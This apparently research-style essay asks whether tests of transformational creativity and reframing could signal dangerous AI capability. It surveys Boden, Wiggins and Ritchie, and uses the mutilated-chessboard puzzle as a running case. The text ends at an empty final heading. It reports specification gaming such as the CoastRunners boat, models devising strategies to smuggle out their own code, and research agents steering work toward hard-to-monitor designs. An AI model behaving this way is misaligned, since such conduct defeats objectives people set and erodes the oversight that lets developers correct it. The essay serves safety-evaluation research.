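# Measuring Open-Ended Novelty in AI Systems as a Sign of Dangerous Capability

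## What is being measured and why it might signal danger

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that builds programs to compose music, draw, joke or form scientific hypotheses, and studies how to judge the results. Its researchers have spent decades trying to tell whether a program produces anything new. They have also tried to answer a harder question, which is whether a program can change the terms of a problem instead of searching within them. Safety evaluators test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, and want to find those abilities before anyone gets hurt. A system that can discard the assumptions built into a problem may find solutions that the people who posed it never considered, and some of those solutions may be dangerous. A test from creativity research might therefore also serve as a safety warning, but that depends first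 on what the test measures.

### Boden's account of creativity

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) defines a person or program as creative if it produces ideas or artifacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". The definition does not specify whose standard applies to any of these three words.

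Novelty is difference from some body of earlier work, and a claim of novelty is meaningless until someone specifies that body. Boden distinguishes psychological creativity (P-creativity), which produces ideas new to the person who has them, from historical creativity (H-creativity), which produces ideas that nobody, so far as anyone knows, has had before. The first compares an idea with the person's own past thoughts, and the second compares it with the whole human record. In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

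Language models learn from an enormous sample of human writing. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) observes that as these models absorb more information, the gap shrinks between what is new to the model and what is new to humanity. The paper gives this as one reason for measuring only P-creativity. The other reason is practical. Outside a few areas with checkable open problems, such as conjectures in mathematics, hardly anyone can establish that an idea has never occurred before, whereas measuring novelty to the model requires only a record of its earlier behaviour. These two reasons fit together less well than they seem to, because the first concerns what a model knows and the second concerns what it has produced. A model's habitual answers cover much less than it knows, so an answer can differ from everything in the record and still be in a textbook.

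Value is no easier to define. Boden declined even to count the meanings of "valuable", since tastes vary between cultures and change with fashion. In practice an evaluator has to pick a standard and judge an output's value by it. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins objected that surprise is a property of whoever receives the work, not of the system that made it. A judge may therefore find an output surprising only because they are ill-informed.

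Boden still uses surprise to distinguish three ways of arriving at an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system, and it surprises people in the way an outsider winning a horse race does. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas inside an existing conceptual space, which surprises people because they had not noticed that their way of thinking allowed those ideas. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so its results seem impossible to people because the old rules ruled them out.

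A conceptual space is the set of ideas that the accepted rules and assumptions of a domain allow. Those rules are mostly implicit. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) compares them to a grammar. Anyone who follows English syntax will produce English sentences, including some that nobody has spoken before. Spaces differ in size. Players have made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, while chess has a finite but astronomically large number of moves.

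Boden's standard example of a transformation is benzene. Suppose chemists hold that every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms. They can discover new molecules for years by lengthening the string or changing what is attached to it, but they will never find a ring, because the space they are searching contains only strings. When Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, he changed one constraint, from an open curve to a closed one, and opened up aromatic chemistry, which his successors then explored in the ordinary way. An evaluator can't reliably identify a transformation by the size of the step. A strange enough string might differ more from every known molecule than a six-carbon ring does, and finding it would still be exploration.

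Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so she counts small tweaks as exploration and leaves it to judgement whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, complained that she never says plainly what a conceptual space is. If rules combining basic elements generate the space, he asked, what are the elements of *Hamlet*, or of a pot that a potter shapes from a lump of clay? He also doubted that the benzene story was good history of chemistry. His objection about elements is strongest in the arts. In chemistry or programming one can at least try to write the rules down, and Wiggins set out to do so formally.

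Changing the rules is also easy by itself. Boden described evolutionary programs that alter their own rules at random and breed from the best results. She wrote that making the transformations was "relatively easy". Stating what makes a result good was harder, so in the art programs a person chose the best results. A measure that rewarded rule-breaking for its own sake would give random output a high score.

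Reframing is the form of this ability that matters for problem-solving. It means replacing the representation or assumptions under which someone posed a problem, so that the solver can find different solutions. Reframing can be a smaller change than Kekulé's ring, since a solver may drop an assumption specific to one problem without changing the wider domain.

### Dangerous capabilities, and what a system tends to do

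*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the kind of safety testing to which a reframing score would have to contribute. It calls for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to do so. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims have gone wrong. In this setting, a dangerous-capability signal is a measurement that should make a developer or regulator act before harm occurs. Companies' safety frameworks attach thresholds to such measurements.

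"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model escaping its environment and running copies of itself). Most of the list describes skill at things people already know how to do. Originality appears only in the details of the entries, which say that a model might contribute to discoveries that unlock new weapons, or devise "creative strategies" for smuggling out its own code.

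The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes capability, the tasks a model can complete, from propensity, the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A poor result can therefore mean that the system lacks the ability or that the test did not elicit it. This ambiguity comes up constantly in testing for reframing, because a model's use of the conventional route to solve a problem is no evidence either way about whether it could have found another.

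Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They begin with a standard model from the theory of mental testing, in which the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ a number that sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

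$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $A$ is a scaling factor, and success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The paper's example is a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance, so both choose badly even though they can do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of language models, propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone.

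The four propensities they tested did not include a tendency to reframe, but the two curves suggest how to think about one. Reframing acts like an ability on a puzzle that nobody can solve without dropping an assumption, but on ordinary work with a fixed brief, a system that reframes too readily will rewrite the brief. An evaluator can measure how well a system reframes when a problem demands it and learn little about how often it does so unprompted. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools and put under pressure, supports measuring the two separately, because it found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity.

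### Specification gaming and autonomous research

If reframing does lead to harm, one would expect to see it early in two places. One is specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way,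 the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The agent controlling the boat did not reframe its task, because it never had the rule it broke. This looks like reframing to the designers because the rule was so obvious to them that nobody had written it down. The agent had only controls and a score, and it searched for ways to raise the score. In Boden's terms, it explored a space that was larger than its designers supposed. A language model may well represent the intended goal that it then sidesteps, because its training text is full of races and of what people want from them. The same outcome is therefore evidence of reframing only if the system held the assumption and set it aside.

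The other place to look is autonomous research, which an AI system carries through from plan to experiment to interpretation without routine human direction. Authors differ on how much the system must decide for itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an openly released language model, grades autonomy in levels. A system just below full autonomy plans and iterates within goals that humans set, while a fully autonomous system also identifies what to research. The developers placed experimentation and deployment just below full autonomy, and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms two levels further down.

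*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary between executing research and setting its direction. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development led by AI agents rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, by the company's own figures, though people still set the higher-level directions. Outside the large companies, Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a system on a laptop choose its own question and carry it through to a revised paper, with no research input from humans. All five reported runs finished, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a scientific workshop. But a person had set the research area in a sentence or two of instructions, and when Fujimura reworded them during development, the topics of the system's questions changed a great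 deal.

Choosing a question also differs from changing the concepts used to ask it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces attempts to have machines change their concepts back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and considers how a machine can transform its own representational language to be an unresolved problem.

### Why reframing might be a warning, and why it might not

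The argument for watching reframing is that overseers write objectives, filters and tests with only the routes they can imagine in mind. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-routing task whose designer unknowingly assumes that the road system's software has no security holes. This is one of the details that "simply never occurred to the designer". A system that can notice and drop such assumptions can take routes its overseers have not guarded against.

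In research, the same ability would apply to higher-level decisions. Pistillo and colleagues worry that once agents set priorities, people will lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and how, and that a misaligned agent could steer a company towards model designs that are hard to monitor. Reviewers would find such a choice harder to catch than a bad line of code. If the same ability underlies both the gaming and the research, evaluators could test for it early with harmless puzzles. Shevlane and colleagues already recommend studying weaker models for warning signs before a large training run.

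But reframing is also what people want from AI. Albalak and colleagues note that the great promises made for AI, including new cures and inventions, are promises of creative work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. The same sort of ingenuity produces gaming, and the difference is whether the program's goal matches what its designers want. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. People would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every solution like Move 37.

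Much harm requires no reframing. A model that talks someone through assembling a known weapon stays within an existing conceptual space, as does an agent that poisons training data by a published method. Research is also mostly exploration. Boden remarks that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had opened. AI could therefore speed up dangerous research a great deal while scoring poorly on any test of reframing. Evaluators could still use a reframing score to monitor one route to harm and other tests to monitor the rest, but they could not treat a low score as reassurance.

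Some of this dispute no experiment will settle. How many false alarms to put up with, or how much useful invention to give up for safety, is for someone to decide. Other parts are plain empirical claims:

- Reframing is one ability. If a model that abandons a bad assumption in a geometry puzzle is no likelier to do so in a programming task, there is no general score to watch.
- The score predicts specification gaming among systems of equal general ability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may find loopholes that a poorer one misses, so a raw correlation with gaming could reflect nothing more than competence. A useful score needs specificity over capability, meaning that it still predicts something after general ability has been accounted for.
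- The score predicts how far a system can take research without human direction, again beyond what general ability predicts.
- The score rises before the harmful behaviour appears. If the two arrive together, the test may help to explain an incident, but it comes too late to prevent one.

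## Defining a reframing precisely enough to count one

To count reframings, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding which of a system's answers contain one. A famous puzzle shows where such rules go wrong. An 8 by 8 chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each domino covers two adjacent squares?

Someone who starts laying dominoes will fail every time without finding out why. The reason is that every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. The solver reframes the problem by noticing the colours and treating the board as two totals, one for each colour, instead of as a set of places to put dominoes.

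### The same verdict by other routes

In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), the computer scientist John McCarthy used this board to define a creative solution, deliberately without reference to the solver. He called a solution creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the problem statement nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. The colour proof qualifies because the problem is only about squares and dominoes.

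McCarthy's lectures on the puzzle led to an informal competition to find the least creative solution. Shmuel Winograd of IBM used odd and even numbers. The top row has seven squares and horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of dominoes must extend down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number must extend down again, and so on through all seven gaps between rows. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument applied to columns gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. Marvin Minsky of MIT worked inwards along the diagonals from each missing corner, counting the dominoes that had to cross from one diagonal to the next, and found that two squares on the longest diagonal could not be covered.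 Neither proof uses colour, and McCarthy decided that both were creative after all.

Only the computer proofs struck him as "genuinely non-creative". Two programs proved that no assignment of values could satisfy a logical formula with 256 true-or-false variables, one for each combination of a square and a direction in which a domino might point. One program took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. Winograd, Minsky and the programs all reached the same answer, so an evaluator who sees only the word "impossible" can't tell whether any reframing took place.

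A solver can handle a bigger board without reformulating the problem. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) notes that proofs by resolution, a basic method of automated logic, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. The solver in that paper copes by scanning the board column by column and writing its proofs in extended resolution, which lets a program define new variables as it goes. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) adds modular arithmetic to extended resolution and handles boards more than 1,000 squares wide. On a literal reading of McCarthy's definition, every new variable might count as a concept absent from the problem statement, and these solvers would be credited with thousands of creative steps.

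*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a solver that changes the representation. Instead of using general search, it converts the layout into counting constraints. It solved all five validation problems, while the baseline solved two. But the conversion is part of the program, which applies it to every suitable board. If this is a reframing, it happened while the solver was being built, and a test of the finished program would credit it to the wrong system.

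### Wiggins's three sets of rules

McCarthy's definition concerns solutions. Wiggins modelled the system that produces them, starting from a universe $U$ of every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including an empty concept from which a search can begin. For the board, $U$ contains every arrangement of dominoes and every argument about them, along with everything irrelevant. Three sets of rules operate on it:

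- The constraining rules $R$ settle what counts as the kind of thing wanted. They give each concept a score from 0 to 1, and the conceptual space $C$ is the set of concepts that score at least 0.5.
- The search rules $T$ describe how a particular solver gets from the concepts it has to new ones.
- The evaluation rules $E$ settle which concepts are any good.

Suppose $R$ allows only arrangements of non-overlapping dominoes on the 62 squares. $T$ puts a domino on the next empty square and backs up when stuck. $E$ accepts anything that settles whether a covering exists. The colour proof is not an arrangement of dominoes, so it lies outside $C$, and a solver that finds it has changed $R$.

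Now suppose that $R$ admits any valid argument about the board. Then $C$ already contains the colour proof, but a solver that only lays dominoes can't reach it without changing $T$. Finally, suppose that the solver's $T$ already includes the instruction "colour the squares and count", a stock trick in competition mathematics. Finding the proof is then just exploration. The solver writes the same few lines in all three cases.

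Wiggins takes $R$ to be what a community agrees on and $T$ to be an individual's technique. An expert organist and a struggling student may share the rules of Bach's chorale harmony and differ only in $T$. A change of $R$ therefore amounts to a paradigm shift, even if a small one, while a change of $T$ does not. But he notes that a new space may add only one concept to the old one, while an explorer may find something important in a part of the old space that hardly anyone can reach. He concludes that Boden's boundary between exploring and transforming is "ill-defined", and that the different events are "probably often indistinguishable" from outside.

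A test that sees only outputs has the same problem. This matters little for some purposes. An overseer who was counting on a system not to find a certain route loses that protection whether the system changed $R$, changed $T$ or already knew the trick. The difference matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a system that already knew one trick may know no others, whereas a system that can revise its own rules may do so again on a problem that nobody has prepared for.

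Wiggins still thinks the distinction is real, and locates it in the process. A solver can search for better rules just as it searches $U$ for better answers, because its rules are expressions in some language that can also be searched. Transformation is then exploration at the meta-level, with its own constraining, search and evaluation rules. A new set of rules is worth having if it adds at least one new concept that is valuable under the original $E$. On the domino board, a meta-level search would try describing the board by rows, diagonals and colours, and keep the descriptions that allow a proof. Buchanan (2001), in *Creativity at the Metalevel*, had already argued that this level was the key to creativity.

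Wiggins adds that the solver must be in some sense aware of the rules it is applying. If it stumbled on the colours, he would call that serendipity. A finished proof doesn't show whether the solver had this awareness, so an evaluator who wanted to apply the condition would need evidence of the process, such as a record of the descriptions the solver tried and gave up.

### Getting stuck and breaking the rules

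Wiggins named some situations that should prompt a change of rules. Uninspiration occurs when there is nothing of value where the solver is searching. Aberration occurs when the search produces concepts that $R$ excludes. $B$ is the set of aberrant concepts, and $V$ is the subset of $B$ that is valuable under $E$.

| Condition | Definition | On the domino board | Wiggins's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
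| Hopeless uninspiration | $U$ contains nothing of value | $E$ accepts only a complete covering, and none exists | The designer has to step in |
| Conceptual uninspiration | $C$ contains nothing of value | $E$ accepts proofs, but $R$ admits only arrangements | Change $R$ or $E$, or rely on aberration |
| Generative uninspiration | The solver can reach nothing of value | $R$ admits proofs, but $T$ only lays dominoes | Usually, change $T$ |
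| Perfect aberration | $V = B$, and $B$ is not empty | Everything the solver writes outside $R$ is a valid proof | Widen $R$ to take it in |
| Productive aberration | $V$ is part of $B$ | The solver counts colours, but also proposes sawing a domino in half | Widen $R$ for the proof and change $T$ to avoid the saw |
| Pointless aberration | $V$ is empty, and $B$ is not | The solver only proposes sawing | Change $T$ |

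Test designers can easily be too unimaginative in how they score answers. An evaluator who awards points only for coverings will give every solver zero on this puzzle, even the one that proved no covering exists.

Aberration is the most practical idea in the framework because an evaluator can detect it from outside the system. Given a written $R$, anyone can check whether an output breaks those rules and whether it has value, so two people could count aberrations separately and compare their results. An aberration is not enough to show transformation, since the system may never have held the rules it broke. Specification gaming also counts as aberration when the stated objective serves as $E$.

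### Definitions that let too much in

Boden claims that high creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. In *The Transformational Creativity Hypothesis* (2006), the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie judged the terms too vague to support falsifiable claims. No observation could count against Boden's claim until someone has said what transforming a space consists of.

In Wiggins's formal version, the meta-level sorts possible systems into acceptable, valued and reachable ones, but Wiggins never defined when one system is a transformation of another. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) points out this omission and supplies a definition. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the function that scores every concept for acceptability, which is the role of $R$ in Wiggins's version. A new system is a transformation of an old one if a meta-level search can get from the old to the new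 and the two have different $\mathcal{N}$.

He warned that the two functions might differ on only one element. The scores are also graded, so by this definition a solver transforms its space if it raises its score for one odd arrangement of dominoes from 0.60 to 0.61, but not if it switches from laying dominoes to counting colours under rules that allowed both from the start.

Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, turned to formal learning theory, which studies what a learner can work out from examples. They imagine a record-shop assistant whose client wants "grey music" and will explain the genre only by naming songs. After each song the assistant may revise his idea of the genre. Let $\sigma$ be the sequence of examples so far, $a$ the next one and $M(\sigma)$ the learner's current hypothesis. The new example is transformative if

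$$M(\sigma) \neq M(\sigma \diamond a)$$

where $\sigma \diamond a$ is the old sequence with $a$ added at the end. The example is novel if it does not occur in the inspiring set, the known examples that have guided the learner, which here means everything in $\sigma$.

With both terms defined, they could prove that novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for transformation. It is not sufficient because a learner that always gives the same hypothesis won't change it when it meets a new example. It is not necessary because a learner whose hypothesis is the number of examples so far will change it at every step, even when an example is repeated. Novelty is necessary, however, for a learner that ignores order and repetition, because repeating an old example leaves the inspiring set unchanged, and therefore the hypothesis too.

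The step-counting learner is a simple program that nobody would call creative, so an evaluator can use it as a trivial baseline to check whether a measure rejects it. This measure gives it a perfect score. The definition also concerns receiving an example rather than producing one. If a teacher showed a student the colour proof and it changed her idea of what an answer can look like, that would fully count as transformation.

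Espírito Santo and colleagues also acknowledge that we can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only if we fix when exploration begins. The domino puzzle has been in print since 1946, so the colour proof was very probably in a language model's training data. Learning the proof may have been a transformation if exploration began before training, but if it began at the prompt, the model is exploring what it already learned.

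Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, tried to measure how much a change of rules could alter. They draw a conceptual space as a graph whose nodes are constraints. An arrow runs from one constraint to another if the first presupposes the second, and loops cannot occur. Constraints that presuppose nothing are axioms, and all the others are rules. The transformative potential of a node $v$ is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through others:

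$$T(v) = |\text{depends}(v)|$$

Their theorem is that in any space with at least one rule, the node with the greatest potential is an axiom. The proof starts with the rule that has the most dependants. Like every rule, it presupposes some other node $u$. The rule and everything that depends on it also depend on $u$, so $u$ has at least one more dependant than the rule does. No other rule has more dependants than this one, so $u$ must be an axiom. Their historical cases fit the pattern. For example, when relativity replaced absolute space and time, the formula for momentum that rested on them also had to change.

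An axiom's potential depends on how someone writes the rules down. Suppose the axiom for the domino board is "an answer is a set of domino positions", and one rule depends on it, "dominoes stay on the board and do not overlap". The axiom has a potential of 1. If the rule is written as two, "dominoes stay on the board" and "dominoes do not overlap", the potential is 2, although the same arrangements are allowed. Splitting a rule can also change which axiom ranks higher. If a rival axiom has two dependants, splitting the domino rule into three moves the domino axiom from below the rival to above it.

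The definition also permits a worse case, a constraint that excludes nothing. Every other constraint is a subset of it, so it becomes the only axiom and has the highest potential in the graph. The theorem still holds, because it follows from the definition of "axiom" used here, but the count can't serve as a score unless someone first fixes how finely to divide the rules. Schapiro and colleagues expect the theory to suit formal subjects such as mathematics best. They offer it to explain why certain changes had such far-reaching effects, not to reconstruct how anyone made them.

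### Reframing as a change in what is easy to reach

Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), drop the constraining rules altogether. In their view a ring-shaped benzene molecule was never invalid to Kekulé, only too unusual for him to be likely to see. They give each solver a topology, which is roughly the probability

$$P(r \mid L)$$

of discovering an idea $r$ given the log $L$ of ideas it already has. Exploration uses one topology to look for new ideas. When the solver gets stuck, it can search for a different topology, one that brings formerly distant ideas close. On the domino board, the colour proof is a remote possibility for someone who has been laying dominoes for an hour. For someone who has begun to think in totals, it is nearly the next thing to try.

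This definition suits language models better than a list of rules does, because an evaluator can sample a model many times and count how often an idea comes up. Suppose a model finds the colour proof in 2 of 100 attempts at first and in 70 of 100 after working on a different puzzle. The proof has become easier for the model to find, and the evaluator can show this without deciding whether the proof was allowed before. But all learning changes such probabilities, and so does a hint in the prompt. The evaluator therefore has to choose how large a shift counts as a reframing and make sure that the system, not the prompt, produced it.

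Luke and Cronin also found that their own field had paid the subject little attention. Of 755 papers at its main conference from 2010 to 2025, 79 used the word "transformational" and only 37 seriously discussed transformational creativity. They think it should be the field's main business, but they concede that computers may not need to reframe, which could undermine the whole project. People may need to because they have small working memories and strong biases, and computers may have these limits to a much lesser degree. For example, the solvers that settle the domino board by brute logic do so without reframing it.

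*The next Fourier transform* (2026) defines an innovation as a change in how much work it takes to carry a solution from one problem to another, rather than in terms of probabilities. Problems that were distinct before must remain distinct afterwards. Otherwise, someone could claim to have unified two problems merely by relabelling them as one. On the domino board, the corresponding test is to remove a different pair of squares of the same colour. A solver that lays dominoes has to start again, while one that counts colours can see the answer immediately. Minsky's diagonal proof is specific to the 8 by 8 board, but McCarthy notes that Winograd's idea works for any two squares of the same colour. Easy transfer is therefore evidence of a good representation, but it doesn't show which one the solver has or when the solver acquired it.

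### Requirements that stay and assumptions that may go

Sawing a domino in half also breaks an assumption. To exclude moves like that, a definition needs to separate the assumptions a solver may drop from the requirements it must keep. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, built this separation into a set of procedures for prompting language models. For a problem $P$, they write $H$ for the fixed requirements and use $R$ for the changeable rules alone. The admissible solutions are

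$$S(P, H, R) = \{s : s \text{ addresses } P \text{ and satisfies both } H \text{ and } R\}$$

Exploration means looking for new solutions with $R$ fixed. Transformation means replacing $R$ with some $R'$, leaving $H$ unchanged, and searching again. The model first lists the assumptions it might change. It then proposes five modifications, each of which may remove, relax, invert, add or replace an assumption. For each modification, it judges, yes or no, whether the change preserves the goal, preserves the core difficulty, and opens up a different region of solutions. On the domino board, "reason about one placement at a time" belongs in $R$, and "a domino covers two adjacent squares" belongs in $H$. The saw would fail the check on preserving the goal.

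The rule-changing procedure had mixed results. On three design tasks, ten doctoral students rated GPT-4o's solutions for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a creativity score between 0 and 1. Among the methods that used GPT-4o, the rule-changing procedure scored highest on a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge (0.68, next best 0.65) and on an electricity tariff (0.62, next best 0.56). On a plan for social cohesion it scored 0.55, behind two others at 0.56. On 100 tasks in which a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, generated scientific hypotheses, the rule-changing procedure came sixth of seven methods, winning 17.3 percent of pairwise comparisons, while the exploratory procedure came first with 32.7 percent.

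To isolate the effect of changing the rules, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani removed only that step. An AI judge preferred the full version in 54.2 percent of comparisons on the same 100 tasks. If each task were a coin toss, chance alone would often produce a gap that size, so this is weak evidence that changing the rules had much effect.

Their failure analysis is more useful to a test designer because it identified reframings that a test of final answers alone would have missed. In some cases the model found a promising change of rules but then wrote a final answer that ignored the consequences of that change. When the researchers made the model work out those consequences in such cases, its average rank rose from seventh to 2.5.

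### What to fix before the test

The evaluator first has to write down the exact terms in which the system receives the problem, because the choice of vocabulary can decide in advance whether a solution counts as a reframing. McCarthy conceded that the word "checkerboard" arguably implies the colours and that an 8 by 8 array would be purer, although people tend to dismiss the colours as irrelevant at first. He also gave a version in elementary logic, whose vocabulary can be used to specify which squares share a domino but not to express colours, or even the number of squares of a given kind. The colour, row and diagonal proofs all use something outside that vocabulary, but perhaps none of them goes beyond ordinary English with some school arithmetic.

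The evaluator should also list the requirements that nobody may change, the assumptions that a solver may drop, and the techniques that the system probably learned in training. Counting answers that drop an assumption is safer than counting the assumptions, since the number of assumptions depends on how someone divides them up. A system's tools don't determine whether it can reframe a problem. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that agents based on language models cannot approach transformational creativity when they use predetermined tools, because the tools embody our present conception of a domain. But a solver with only pencil and paper can either lay dominoes or count colours. The tools limit what it can write with, and the assumption it drops may be about something else.

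Someone other than the system under test also has to decide the doubtful cases. In Universe of Thoughts, the model itself sorts requirements from assumptions and approves its own changes, which is reasonable for generating ideas but in a test would let the system grade itself. Developers are not neutral either. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) lists a system by Hung and Choy, which recombines users' inputs, among those claimed to be transformational, but reclassifies it as combinational because its rules never change. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* calls testing for transformational creativity an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem, and predicts that people will recognise it only when agents start producing things like a new non-Euclidean geometry. That standard would leave few doubtful cases, but it would be of little use as a warning because the capability would already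 exist.

Once these choices are recorded, an evaluator can count an answer as a reframing if it meets every requirement, breaks a listed assumption and would fail without breaking it. The last condition matters because new vocabulary is easy to add. McCarthy treats defining the colours as a creative step that does not solve the puzzle by itself. The key step is seeing that any set of dominoes covers equal numbers of black and white squares. If a solver mentions the colours but then checks the placements one by one, it has not used the colours, and its answer should not count.

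## Scoring outputs against what the system was given

Counting reframings this way requires a list of assumptions for each problem, and nobody can supply one for a task as open as writing verse. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) proposed a procedure that needs no such list. It uses people's ratings of a program's output and compares that output with the examples that guided the program's construction.

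### Two ratings, two sets and four thresholds

Judges give every output two scores from 0 to 1. Typicality is how well the output fits the intended kind of thing, such as a joke or a poem, and value is how good it is. Researchers tested JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles (a cross between a monkey and a peach is an "ape-ricot"), by asking children only whether each output was a joke (typicality) and how funny it was (value).

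Ritchie defines novelty by two simpler properties, low typicality and absence from the inspiring set. He doesn't ask judges how original an output is, because they would compare it with everything they had ever read, and he wants to know what is new for the program.

Let $I$ be the inspiring set and $R$ the set of outputs (unrelated to Wiggins's rules $R$). The evaluator picks four thresholds. An output is typical if its typicality is at least $\alpha$, untypical if its typicality is at most $\beta$, and valued if its value is at least $\gamma$. The fourth threshold, $\theta$, is the pass mark for each criterion. The 18 criteria fall into nine groups. In the table, "new" means "not in $I$".

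| What the group asks | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Are the outputs the right kind of thing? | 1: average typicality of $R$; 2: typical outputs as a share of $R$; 9: share of $I$ that the program reproduced |
| Are they good? | 3: average value of $R$; 4: valued outputs as a share of $R$ |
| Are they good in a conventional way? | 5: valued outputs as a share of typical ones |
| Are they good in an unconventional way? | Valued, untypical outputs as a share of 6: $R$; 7: all untypical outputs; 8a: all valued outputs |
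| Does the program avoid copying? | 10a: new outputs as a share of $R$ |
| Are the new outputs the right kind of thing? | 11: their average typicality; new, typical outputs as a share of 13: $R$; 15: all new outputs |
| Are the new outputs good? | 12: their average value; new, valued outputs as a share of 14: $R$; 16: all new outputs |
| Are the new outputs good in a conventional way? | 17: valued, typical outputs as a share of new ones |
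| Are the new outputs good in an unconventional way? | 18: valued, untypical outputs as a share of new ones |

Criteria 8a and 10a replace earlier versions that could divide by zero. Three of the 18 matter most for novelty. Write $V_{\gamma,1}(X)$ for the members of a set $X$ with value between $\gamma$ and 1, and $T_{0,\beta}(X)$ for those with typicality between 0 and $\beta$. Then

$$\text{criterion 10a} = 1 - \frac{|I \cap R|}{|R|}$$

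$$\text{criterion 14} = \frac{|V_{\gamma,1}(R - I)|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{criterion 18} = \frac{|V_{\gamma,1}(R - I) \cap T_{0,\beta}(R - I)|}{|R - I|}$$

Suppose a program proposes molecules, and its inspiring set contains only strings of carbon atoms. The program produces 50 different molecules, of which 10 repeat members of the inspiring set. Judges value 18 of the 40 new molecules and find 12 of those 18 untypical. The program scores $1 - 10/50 = 0.80$ on criterion 10a, $18/50 = 0.36$ on criterion 14, and $12/40 = 0.30$ on criterion 18.

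The 12 could all be rings, which the program reached by dropping the single assumption that the string must be open. Or they could be 12 peculiar strings that it found in 12 separate searches without dropping any assumption. If the judges' ratings are the same in both cases, so are all 18 scores. Ritchie accepted this from the start, ignoring a program's internal workings because people routinely judge human artists without knowing their mental processes, and because a definition that favoured one mechanism could not help anyone discover which mechanisms work. He says only that criteria 6 to 8 "might correspond" to Boden's transformational creativity. An evaluator looking for a warning sign can't tell from the scores which program is likelier to drop another assumption.

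### The criteria on working programs

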